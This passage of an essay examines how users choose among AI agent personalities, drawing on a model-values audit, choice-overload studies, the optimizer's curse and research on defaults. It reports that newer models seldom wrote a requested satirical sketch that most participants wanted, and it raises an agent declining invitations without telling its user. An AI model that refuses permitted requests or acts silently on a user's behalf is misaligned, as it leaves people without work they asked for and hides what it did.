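The reason is the same as with betting on a biased coin. If it lands heads 70 percent of the time, always guessing heads is right 70 percent of the time, while guessing heads at random 70 percent of the time is right only 58 percent of the time. Likewise, always choosing autonomy is the best guess about this user if the agent knows nothing about the request. But an agent can see whether the request concerns a resignation letter or a cancer treatment, and someone may want it to defer to her about the letter and challenge her about the treatment.

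The alternative measure, distance, reverses the result for extreme agents. An agent with all its weight on autonomy is 0.68 away from our user, further than Agent A at 0.39 or Agent B at 0.29. Across all participants, the menu of one honesty agent and one autonomy agent has an average distance of 0.817, compared with 0.226 for the 23 real models. Three moderate, well-placed agents do slightly better than the 23, at 0.217. A few distinct agents therefore still have an advantage when measured by distance, but it is much smaller and depends on the agents being moderate.

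The extreme agents also couldn't exist on this test, because each value appears in only four of the ten scenarios. An agent that chose autonomy every time it could, and answered the other six scenarios consistently, would have an autonomy weight of 4/10. Its best possible profile for our user is 0.40 on autonomy, 0.30 on honesty, 0.20 on safety and 0.10 on helpfulness or equity, which scores 0.275. Agent B's regret relative to that agent is 0.07 instead of 0.195. Much of the average regret of 0.140 therefore probably comes from comparing against agents that nobody could build. Mitic and colleagues call the comparison with a single extreme agent a diagnostic, not a recommendation to deploy one.

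The finding that no model puts autonomy first doesn't depend on any of this, since it only requires counting the models' choices. It held in 97 percent of simulations in which each model answered as few questions as a person did. The finding that no model puts helpfulness first held in only 17 percent.

Helpfulness also depends on how the researchers labelled the replies. Many people would call writing the resignation letter as requested helpful, and reviewing the user's savings cautious or even paternalistic. With only one scenario for each pair of values, a single debatable label can change a profile noticeably. People's own top values are also uncertain, because one answer makes up about a tenth of a person's profile, and among those who put helpfulness first, it led their second value by only 0.078 on average.

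Americans recruited online may also want different things from people elsewhere, but there is independent evidence that models express a narrower range of values than their users hold. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday questions, participants chose between answers that reflected more traditional or more secular values, and more concern for security or for self-expression. When 21 models answered the same questions in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

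Another limitation of the audit is that it tested models without any instructions from a user. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. When they asked for four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. The models could evidently give answers that they rarely gave by default. Some of the people with no suitable model may therefore need only a sentence or two of instructions, or a preset that contains them. Mitic and colleagues haven't yet measured how much instructions can change a model's profile.

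### Why companies offer similar agents

The models may be moving further from the people they serve least well. Mitic and colleagues compared older and newer versions in each company's model family. The newer versions put less weight on autonomy in five of the six families and more weight on equity in five.

Almost all of the fall in autonomy came from two low-stakes scenarios, the resignation letter and a satirical sketch about gender stereotypes at work. DeepSeek's older model chose autonomy in 18 of 27 consistent answers to these scenarios, and its newer one in 1 of 35. For OpenAI's GPT models, the count fell from 7 of 30 to 0 of 42. In the two high-stakes scenarios, about a powerful drone and a patient stopping chemotherapy, most models had rarely chosen autonomy in the first place. Claude changed little, and xAI's Grok chose autonomy more often, mainly because it deferred to users more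 when the stakes were high.

The newest models usually did what most participants wanted with the resignation letter, but not with the satirical sketch. For the letter, 64 percent wanted the agent to discuss the decision first. The models moved towards that preference, which left the other participants with hardly any model that would just write the letter. For the sketch, 74 percent wanted the agent to write it as requested, but the newest model in each family did so only 22 percent of the time.

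The trend is statistically significant when families with more versions count for more (p = 0.013), but not when all six count equally (p = 0.18), partly because two families had only two versions. Newer models have come out since and may have reversed the trend. Even so, a user who picks a model because it respects her decisions can't assume that the next version will.

Mitic and colleagues suggest that companies have good commercial reasons to offer similar agents. Each additional agent needs its own safety testing, documentation and monitoring, so these costs rise with the number of agents, not the number of users. Each one can also cause its own scandal. An agent in the middle is easier to defend against critics on every side. The companies also face similar benchmarks and regulators. This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers didn't test it.

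Training may also limit a menu's variety. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies commonly train models on a single reward score fitted to many people's comparisons of answers. In an idealised version of this method, the score ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others dislike. A company that trained every agent on the same score would get a set of compromises, even if it wanted variety.

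Presets avoid some of these costs because a system prompt is much cheaper to make than a new model, but they still need testing, as OpenAI's trouble with Nerdy showed. Mitic and colleagues propose that companies share incident reports and independent certification, as aircraft makers do even though their planes have different control philosophies. Their audit costs between $0.42 and $2.10 per model, so a company could easily afford to check whether a new preset makes different decisions from its existing ones.

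## How the length of a menu affects the choice

Adding agents to a menu can't increase Nadia's menu regret, V(b) − V(m), because the best agent on the longer menu is at least as good as the best on the shorter one. But she still has to find it. If a longer menu makes her choose badly, or give up and keep what she has, V(m) − V(p) grows and may cancel any gain.

### The jam study and its replications

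The best-known evidence comes from a grocery store study that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who came to it a coupon for a dollar off. The table with 24 jams attracted more people, but only 3 percent of them bought a jam, compared with 30 percent at the table with six. The larger display may also have attracted people who were less interested in buying, so Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, prefer the figures for all shoppers, including those who didn't stop, which are 2 percent with 24 jams and 12 percent with six.

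Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those who chose from 6. When offered a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, 12 percent of the people who had chosen from 30 accepted, compared with 48 percent of those who had chosen from 6.

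Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe failed attempts with jam in an upscale German supermarket, with exotic chocolates and with jelly beans. They then combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. The short menus had seven options on average and the long ones 34. For each comparison they calculated how much worse the long menu did than the short one, in standard deviations. The average was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

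The results behind that average varied more than chance would produce. Much of the variation came from a few experiments with very large effects in either direction, and published experiments were somewhat more likely than unpublished ones to find overload. But some of the differences make sense. People who already knew what they liked did better with more options. In one experiment, a longer menu made people less satisfied with their choice only if they had to hurry. In another, it did so only if the experimenters described many features of each option.

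Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations with 7,202 participants and found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult, the chooser is unsure what she wants, or she mainly wants to spend little effort. Once they took these conditions into account, they found a significant overall effect. This doesn't really contradict the earlier average of zero, which depends on how many of the experiments created these conditions.

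The result may also depend on what the researchers measure. Chernev and colleagues found that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching to another option were interchangeable as signs of overload. But McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, used a more detailed model and found that overload varied substantially across six measures as well as with the four conditions. A menu may therefore discourage people from choosing without making those who do choose less satisfied.

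Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer an explanation for the conflicting experiments. They argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a turning point and then falls, and that the turning point varies with the circumstances. Most experiments compare only two menu lengths, so their results depend on where those lengths fall relative to the turning point.

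The single scale used earlier, on which k well-spaced agents leave an average distance of 1/(4k), shows how this could happen. Suppose that considering each agent also costs the user effort worth 0.01 on the same scale. Her total loss is then 1/(4k) + 0.01k, which is lowest with five agents:

| Agents on the menu | Loss from poor fit | Loss from effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.145 |
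| 3 | 0.083 | 0.030 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.213 |

Researchers who compared a menu of two agents with a menu of five would conclude that more choice is better. If they compared five with twenty, they would find overload, and if they compared three with eight, they would find almost no difference. If the user knew the agents well and the effort of considering each one were only 0.0025, the best menu length would be ten. The effort figures are invented, and nobody has measured them for agents.

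### Larger and later tests

Dean and colleagues argue that the usual experiments often miss overload because they check only whether fewer people buy from the larger display. The share who buy should rise with more options, since each person is more likely to find something she wants. Suppose each shopper has the same small chance of liking any given jam enough to buy it, independently of the others. If 12 percent buy from six jams, that chance is about 2 percent per jam, and about 38 percent should buy from 24. If only 20 percent did, a researcher would normally report that more choice had helped, even though nearly half the expected buyers had bought nothing. The 38 percent is probably too high, since someone who likes one exotic jam is likely to like others, but an experiment can still miss overload in this way.

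An experiment tested for choice overload in 1,832 people recruited online. Each person made ten choices between a sure $3.50 and other amounts, written out as sums that took some effort to add up. One choice offered twelve sums and the others only one or two. People took the $3.50 less often with twelve sums than they did on average with the shorter menus, so an ordinary test would probably have found no overload. But they took it more often than they did with some of the short menus, which shouldn't happen if extra options only help. Even going from one sum to two made people take the $3.50 more often than a standard model of choice predicts.

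However, the sums have correct answers, so this experiment is stronger evidence that people avoid arithmetic than that they struggle to work out their own tastes. It also measures only how often they keep the sure option, the equivalent of a ChatGPT user staying on Default.

A field experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba found choice overload even with very short menus. In *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems*, Long, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied 1.6 million shoppers who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it. Each received a message showing that product, alone or with up to three similar ones. Shoppers bought most often when shown two products and less often when shown three or four, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. The drop was larger for expensive items and on working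 days. As much as 64 percent of it came from people who didn't click on anything, which suggests that many of them gave up before comparing the products.

These shoppers had already found something they were interested in, and the message always showed it first, so two might not be the best number for someone starting from nothing. Overload was also strongest among shoppers looking at beauty products, electronics, or food and drink, and weaker for clothing and accessories. Ong (2021), in *Predicting choice-averse and choice-loving behaviors in a field experiment with actual shoppers*, notes that studies of choice overload generally cover only one or two product lines, so most can't show differences between product types.

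Natan (2025), in *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments*, found that as a food-delivery platform's selection grew, it attracted new customers, but existing customers who kept using it ordered less often. Her explanation is that paying attention takes effort and customers know only some of what is on offer. Her model suggests that showing some existing customers fewer options would increase revenue from them.

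An AI company could face the same conflict, because a long list of agents looks good in an advertisement and the subscriber doesn't have to choose from it until later. Ordering fewer meals isn't necessarily bad for the customer, though. Most of these studies measure whether people buy or how they feel about it, which doesn't show whether they picked the option that suits them best.

### Worse choices without overload

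Health insurance provides a more direct test, because researchers can calculate afterwards which plan would have cost each person least. In *When Less is More*, Abaluck and Gruber (2022) studied school employees in Oregon. The state negotiated about a dozen plans, and each school district chose which to offer. Until 2012, a district could offer at most four.

Fewer than half of the employees chose the cheapest plan for them, even though many had only two to four to choose from. On average they could have saved over $500, about 20 percent of what they paid in premiums and medical costs. Removing the limit of four plans cost about another $150 per person.

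More people ended up with a bad plan when the menu was longer because the added plans were worse on average. Abaluck and Gruber tested choice overload as an explanation and rejected it. People used the same rough rules whatever the menu's length, and they weren't noticeably worse at choosing from a longer one. The shorter menus worked because district officials had left out plans that suited few people, so removing plans at random wouldn't have helped.

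Better information helped less than a well-chosen short menu, partly because people tend to keep the plan they have. When employees did switch, they often moved to a plan close to their current one on the comparison sheet, with little regard for how much they would save. An earlier version of the study, *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016), tested software that recommended plans. The software had little effect, largely because people avoided its recommendations.

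If people choose agents in the same way, the number of agents matters less than which ones the company adds. A twentieth agent that is excellent for a few users can lower the average result if many others choose it for its name. In an invented example, a new agent improves results by 20 points for 2 percent of users, but another 10 percent pick it by mistake and lose 5 points each. The average result falls by 0.1 points, because the gains add 0.4 points and the losses subtract 0.5.

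The comparison with health plans has limits. Almost everyone wants to pay less for the same medical care, and Abaluck and Gruber found that employees responded to plans similarly enough for an official to judge a new plan by its effect on the average employee. People disagree much more about when an agent should defer to them, so an official who removed an unpopular agent might leave some users without a good one.

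### What this may mean for agents

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of AI agents on a menu and measured how well people chose. The closest work, *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), tests a display of the different ways one agent could do a task, since an agent given a vague request makes many decisions on the user's behalf. The maps helped people understand why results differed and rely less blindly on the agent, but they also took more mental effort. Most participants preferred them, though some strongly preferred another display. The paper leaves open how many alternatives to show, and says the answer will probably vary between tasks and users.

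Applying the four conditions to agents is therefore an inference. Agents are complex options because they can differ in tone, caution, accuracy and what they do without asking. ChatGPT's menu leaves out most of these differences and gives a name and a short description, which makes choosing easier but may not make the choice better. The task is easy when Nadia picks a tone that she can change back in ten seconds, but harder when she picks an agent that will read and answer her mail.

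Nadia's preferences are also uncertain. She may never have used an assistant that declines invitations, so she may not know how often she would like it to. Someone who has used several assistants for a year is more like the shoppers who benefit from a large selection. Nadia opened the settings to get her mail answered, not to explore personalities, so she probably wants to spend little effort choosing. Someone who enjoys browsing personalities would probably mind a long list less.

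Choice overload therefore seems more likely when users choose from a long list of agents that act than when they choose from a few tones of voice. ChatGPT has seven presets, about as many options as the short menus had in the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed. The Alibaba results suggest that even seven could be too many for someone in a hurry, but shortening this menu probably wouldn't help most users much.

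A company that tests agent menus on users simulated by AI models could wrongly conclude that a very long menu is harmless. In *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), simulated shoppers kept choosing successfully when the researchers overloaded them with options and information. For video games, two existing simulators still had success rates of 70 and 75 percent under severe overload, where people would be expected to put off the decision more often. The researchers had to add a separate component to make the simulated shoppers react more as people do.

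A company that learns from users' picks learns less about Nadia when she chooses Candid from two presets than when she chooses it from twenty. Misbach (2026), in *Choice Context Matters*, reports research showing that people largely ignore this difference when they judge what others like. A designer who makes the same mistake might conclude that Nadia loves bluntness when she only mildly disliked the alternative.

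### The optimizer's curse

Long menus have another drawback, which affects even a user who never gets tired or confused. Suppose Nadia rates several agents after a brief look at each, and every rating is the agent's true value plus a random error. The highest-rated agent probably came first partly by luck, so she will tend to expect too much of it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

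Its size is easy to work out for two equally good agents. Let s be the standard deviation of the errors, and assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The two ratings then differ by 2s/√π on average, or about 1.13s. The higher rating is half that gap above the midpoint, and the midpoint is right on average, so Nadia overrates the winner by about 0.56s. With more agents, the winner's error is the largest of k random draws:

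| Equally good agents rated | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 7 | 1.35s |
| 20 | 1.87s |

When the agents on the menu are equally good, it makes no difference which one Nadia picks. The harm comes when she compares the highest-rated one with something outside the menu. Suppose every agent on the menu is worth 65 points to her, and she knows from long use that her own written instructions give her an agent worth 70. If her ratings have a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating on a menu of two agents will average 67.8, and she will usually keep her instructions. The highest rating will average 70.8 with five agents and 74.3 with twenty, so she will seem to have a good reason to switch to an agent that is actually 5 points worse.

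The optimizer's curse is weaker when one agent is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation error in their original paper, consider three options whose true values are equally spaced. If neighbouring options are one standard error apart, the chooser finds the best one 73 percent of the time and overrates her pick by 0.54 standard errors on average. If they are two standard errors apart, she finds it 92 percent of the time and overrates her pick by 0.21. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse fades more slowly than they first thought.

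Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat high ratings with a measured amount of scepticism, using Bayesian statistics. If the agents' true values have a standard deviation of τ (tau) around their average, the best estimate for an agent is

average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (rating − average).

With τ = 5 and s = 10, the multiplier is 25/125, or 0.2, so an agent that Nadia rated 20 points above average is probably only 4 points better than average. The correction doesn't change the order of agents when all the ratings are equally reliable, but it can when some are less reliable. An agent rated +15 after a thorough test (s = 5, multiplier 0.5) has an estimate of +7.5, so it should rank above one rated +20 from a quick impression, whose estimate is +4. Without the correction, picking the top-rated agent from a long menu favours the agents she knows least about, because luck affects their ratings most.

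Few users will do this calculation. A company could do it for them, or warn them that the top score in a list is probably too high.

### Categories and filters

Grouping options can make a long menu easier to choose from without shortening it. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed, more options made people less satisfied only when the options weren't categorized. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) cites research suggesting that the number of options under each label matters more than the number of labels. If so, twenty-four agents in six groups of four would be easier to handle than the same agents in two groups of twelve. But most of the experiments that found no overload didn't use categories, so categories probably aren't essential for avoiding it.

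For agents, the groups should reflect behaviour that matters to the user. The labels "asks before it sends anything" and "sends routine replies by itself" would help Nadia more than "professional" and "playful". If she picks the right group of four, she considers six labels and four agents instead of 24 agents. If the labels are wrong, she may never see the best agent.

A filter removes agents that don't meet a requirement. Nadia could ask for agents that never write to her boss without permission, which might cut the list from 24 to five. This combines picking an agent with writing a little of her own goals, and it works best for firm rules she can easily put into words. It also limits the optimizer's curse if someone has reliably checked that the agents meet the requirement. Filtering by a noisy score, such as keeping only agents rated above 4.5 stars, doesn't have this advantage because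 it favors agents that got high ratings by luck.

*Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* proposes showing options one after another instead of shortening the list. Nadia could compare two agents, keep the better one and compare it with the next. Each step is easy, but twenty agents take nineteen comparisons, and one mistaken comparison can eliminate the best agent.

### Trials on the user's own tasks

Trying the agents tackles the cause of the curse, which is the error in the ratings. To see how much this is worth, suppose again that agents' true values have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that ratings based on labels have a standard error of 10. A trial reduces the error to 5. The table shows how far above average the top-rated agent looks, and how far above average it really is:

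| How Nadia rates the agents | Agents on the menu | Looks better than average by | Is better than average by |
|---|---|---|---|
| From labels | 7 | 15.1 | 3.0 |
| From labels | 20 | 20.9 | 4.2 |
| After a trial | 7 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| After a trial | 20 | 13.2 | 6.6 |

If Nadia chooses by label, extending the menu from seven agents to twenty gains her 1.2 points. Trying out the original seven gains her 1.8, so with these numbers the company should offer trials before it adds thirteen agents. With trials, the same extension gains her 1.8 points instead of 1.2. The calculation assumes that the new agents are as good on average as the old ones. If they are worse, as the extra insurance plans were, the longer menu may gain her nothing.

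Some trials need little of the user's attention. Nadia has already decided on hundreds of invitations, so twenty agents could each decide on fifty of them without seeing her answers, and a program could calculate how often each agent matched her. She wouldn't have to read any replies. This could work better than relying on her judgment, since people in Ellis and Huang's experiment did little better than chance when choosing between just two agents.

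An agent's score on fifty invitations still depends a lot on luck. If its true match rate is 80 percent, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points. Among twenty such agents with independent errors, the best would score about 90 percent. In practice, agents built on the same model would make many of the same mistakes on the same invitations, so the best score would exceed the true rate by less. Nadia can get a fair estimate by testing the winner on fifty invitations that weren't used to choose it. Halving the error takes four times as many invitations, so it makes sense to test every agent briefly and then use most of the invitations to test the best few.

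The past invitations also have to resemble the future ones, so if Nadia wants to go out less, she would first have to mark the acceptances she regrets. Dinner bookings are harder to test, because an agent may choose a restaurant she has never been to, which she would have to judge herself. A trial of fifty tasks will probably include few rare cases, such as a message to her boss, and a short trial can't show whether the agent's persona fades after weeks of use. She would also have to let twenty agents read her mail, some perhaps made by strangers, unless the company ran the whole test on its own systems.

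## How much the default decides

Trials and filters can help Nadia only if she opens the menu. If she never does, V(m) − V(p) is the difference between the default and the best agent on the menu. That difference may be zero, since she might have picked the default anyway. So it matters why people keep a default as well as how many do.

People keep defaults partly because keeping them takes no effort. Changing ChatGPT's default personality takes only a few clicks, and according to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, the new one applies to existing chats too. But Nadia also has to work out whether another preset would suit her better, which takes longer.

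A default can also look like a recommendation. Nadia may assume that OpenAI chose its standard style because it suits most people. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

Finally, people judge the other options against the default. They tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. If Efficient is quicker but less friendly than what Nadia is used to, she may mind losing the friendliness more than she enjoys saving time. In another experiment, people liked a policy more when researchers arbitrarily labelled it the status quo.

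### The size of the effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each comparison tested an opt-out design, in which people get something unless they refuse it, against an opt-in design, in which they get it only if they ask. On average, opt-out designs raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the average increase was 27 percentage points, which would raise uptake from 40 percent to about 67 percent, for example.

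The results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. About 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on purchases of products and services and smaller effects on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold weaker preferences about what they buy.

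Two trained raters also judged how strongly each of the three mechanisms was at work in each study. Defaults had larger effects when they looked more like a recommendation or more like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, perhaps because the experiments rarely made it hard to leave the default. Governments and companies sometimes do. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement.

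ChatGPT's default has several of the features that were associated with larger effects. It is part of a consumer product, OpenAI presents it as the standard style, and many users have had it for years. But the researchers stopped collecting studies in May 2017, so none of them involved an assistant like ChatGPT.

### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without limiting what people can choose. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues argued that this average was much too high because studies in which a nudge works are more likely to be published. When they corrected for this, the average fell to 0.04.

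The correction reduced the average effect from 0.25 to zero for nudges that provide information, and from 0.22 to 0.01 for those that help people follow through, such as reminders. Defaults belong to a third category, changes to the structure of the choice, where the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of uncertainty from 0 to 0.43. For this category, the data fitted an average of zero about as well as a positive one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the category's average was 0.23 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one.

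Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object that neither the original average nor the corrected one means much. They looked at the most extreme effects of nudges on food choices. The largest, 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served 50 percent more pasta on some days and found that customers ate more of it. The smallest, −0.24, came from moving the vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu. The average of the two, 1.42, doesn't help predict what either change would do. They also point out that publication bias could understate the effect of defaults, since researchers may not test an effect that everyone already knows is large.

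Maier and colleagues replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agree that some nudges may work, and would now add "overall" to their title. But they think the average is still useful to a policymaker deciding whether to use more nudges in general. They estimate that only 21.5 percent of the nudges academics have studied have a true effect above 0.3.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 reassessment from Replication Index, questions an assumption behind the correction. Maier and colleagues modelled the true effects of nudges as a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91 percent of the effects in the data are positive. The model therefore implies that researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. But the same pattern could also arise if most nudges have small positive effects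 and a few have large ones, and the data alone can't show which explanation is right.

Replication Index also calculates that, in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. This doesn't show that nudges work on average, because the positive half of a bell curve with the same spread but centred on zero would also average 0.26. Another method, which doesn't assume a bell curve, gives an average of 0.37 for the positive effects, but it also leaves out the nudges that backfired.

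None of this shows that defaults don't work. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check for publication bias suggested that the missing studies had larger effects, though such checks are unreliable when studies differ this much. Workplace records are more convincing. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) cites research on American retirement savings plans in which making enrolment the default raised participation among new employees by more than fifty percentage points. Publication bias could hardly produce an effect that large. Still, the objection to averages applies to defaults too. An average of 27 points across organ donation, insurance and carbon offsets poorly predicts how many people would keep a chatbot's default personality.

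### Inertia and preference

People may keep a default because they like it, because they have never thought about it, or because they don't know how good the alternatives are. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues designed a field experiment to separate these explanations. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of the 1,461 people who kept the extension for the full two months, 96 percent used Google at the start.

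The researchers assigned the Google users to different groups at random. Everyone could go back to Google once any paid period was over.

| What happened to the Google users | Share of searches on Bing near the end |
|---|---|
| They chose a default and learned how to set it | 2.5% |
| They got an offer of $1 to $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then chose a default | 22% |
| They got an offer of $10 to use Bing for two days, then no further instructions | 40% |

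When Google users had to choose a search engine, hardly any moved to Bing, so most weren't using Google merely out of inertia. But of those who switched to Bing for $10 and used it for two weeks, 33 percent stayed when they had to choose again. In a later survey of people who stayed, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected. Their first choice had been a real one, but they had made it without knowing Bing well.

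Inertia helped keep some people on Bing after they had switched for two days and then heard nothing more. Among those who took the offer, Bing's share was still 46 percent after two months. When the researchers asked them why they were still using Bing, 38 percent said they wanted to, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effort of switching is negligible, but that 34 percent of users never pay attention to which search engine they have.

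How much harm this inertia does depends on how well the default suits people. In the researchers' model, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent, but the average user would gain only the equivalent of $6 a year. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points and cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would stay with a search engine they like much less. Showing people a choice screen when they first install Chrome, as EU law requires, would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points.

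These were paid survey participants, younger and better educated than Americans in general, choosing between two products that do nearly the same job. Many of them had weak preferences, since an offer of $1 moved 31 percent of searches to Bing for two weeks. People may care more about an agent that answers their mail, but those who have kept ChatGPT's default for a year haven't necessarily chosen it. A pop-up asking them to pick from seven assistants might not help much, because they would know their current one far better than the other six. They would probably learn more by using another preset for two weeks and then being asked which one they want to keep.

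### How many people change their assistant

Figures on how many people customise their assistant are hard to find. *3 hidden ChatGPT settings most people never turn on* (Caswell, 2026) lists custom instructions as one of the three but gives no number. The closest figure for personalities is that Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses. If all seven alternatives to the default had been equally popular, together they would have produced about 17.5 percent, but Nerdy may not have been typical, and the figure counts responses rather than users.

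Surveys could fill this gap, but asking people about a setting can lead them to change it. A questionnaire in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) guided ChatGPT users through their settings, asked whether they had known about the memory feature, and invited those without custom instructions to write some if they wanted to. A count of users with custom instructions after such an invitation could include people who wouldn't have written them unprompted.

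Users do change some settings, as most Health users did when they let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. A request for permission interrupts people and reminds them that they can change the setting, while a tone that is slightly wrong for them probably doesn't.

A company could measure how much its default decides by giving new users different defaults at random. Suppose 80 percent of those who start with Candid keep it, and 80 percent of those who start with Friendly keep that. Since 20 percent of users would leave Candid and 20 percent would leave Friendly, at least 60 percent would keep whichever they got, so the company has made the choice for them. Without such a test, a high share of users on the default could mean that it suits nearly everyone or that almost no one has looked at the alternatives.

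### When to make people choose

A company can require users to choose before the agent starts, instead of setting a default. Carroll and colleagues studied an American financial company that did something similar with its retirement savings plan. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join, and only about 5 percent did not return it. The company then switched to a telephone system, and employees stayed out of the plan unless they called.

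Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher with the form than with the telephone system. Employees who had to decide chose, on average, about the same savings rates that the later employees reached after thirty months. The deadline therefore seems to have made employees decide sooner without making them careless.

A reminder may not have the same effect. At another company, researchers sent a survey about retirement saving to employees who hadn't joined the plan. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3 percent joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of the 1,380 who didn't answer and probably never read it.

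Whether forcing a choice is worthwhile depends on how much users differ, how long they put off switching, and how well they know what they want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users each need one of two agents. The first asks before it sends anything, and the second sends routine replies by itself. A user loses 3 points from the effort of choosing and 2 points for each month with the wrong agent. If the company makes the first agent the default, users who prefer the second take six months to switch, so each of them loses 6 × 2 + 3 = 15 points. If the company forces a choice instead, every user loses 3 points at the start.

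| Users who prefer the other agent | Delay before switching | Wrong picks when forced to choose | Total loss with the default | Total loss with a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months | none | 150 | 300 |
| 40 | 6 months | none | 600 | 300 |
| 40 | none | none | 120 | 300 |
| 40 | 6 months | 25 | 600 | 675 |

If only ten of the hundred users want the other agent, the default is better because it spares ninety people a decision. The two approaches are equal at twenty, and the forced choice is better at forty. If nobody delays, the default is better however much users differ, since only those who want to switch have to make the effort. Carroll and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a more general model, where the effort of choosing varies from day to day. People who don't procrastinate can wait for a convenient moment to choose, which a deadline would prevent.

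In the last row, a quarter of the users pick the wrong agent when they have to choose, and each takes six months to correct the mistake, which is enough to make the default better again. Carroll and colleagues make a similar distinction within retirement plans. They think most employees know roughly how much they want to save, so it makes sense to ask them, but that many know too little about investments to choose well between funds, so a good default is better for that choice. Nadia probably knows whether she wants an agent to write to her boss without asking, but she may have no idea whether she would work better with Candid or Efficient. A company could ask her the first question during setup and set a default for the second.

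A company can also make choosing easier. Some employers sent workers who hadn't joined the retirement plan a card with one savings rate and one set of investments already filled in. Workers only had to sign and post it. The card and a similar website raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points compared with leaving people out by default and offering no ready-made option. An assistant could suggest a single preset and ask for a yes or no. This works best when a few options suit most people, because a card that lists many options makes choosing hard again.

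Because people procrastinate, a user can also lose more from a mild mismatch than from a serious one. Someone who loses 2 points a month may put up with it for half a year and lose 15 points in all, while someone who loses 10 points a month may switch at once and lose only 3. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues find that the best default is sometimes at one extreme of what people want. Such a default suits some users well and is so clearly wrong for others that they soon change it, whereas a default in the middle might leave many people slightly dissatisfied for years.

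Asking before every message could be a default of this kind for an agent that handles mail. Users who find the questions tiresome will notice them on the first day and can turn them off. If the agent instead declined unimportant-looking invitations by default without telling her, Nadia could miss them for months before learning that she could change the setting.

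## Whether the agents people prefer serve them well

Suppose Nadia does open the menu, tries several agents on her own messages and picks the one she likes best. She has chosen from experience rather than relying on a label or a default. The agent may still serve her badly, because she judges it by how the conversations feel, and some of its effects come later.

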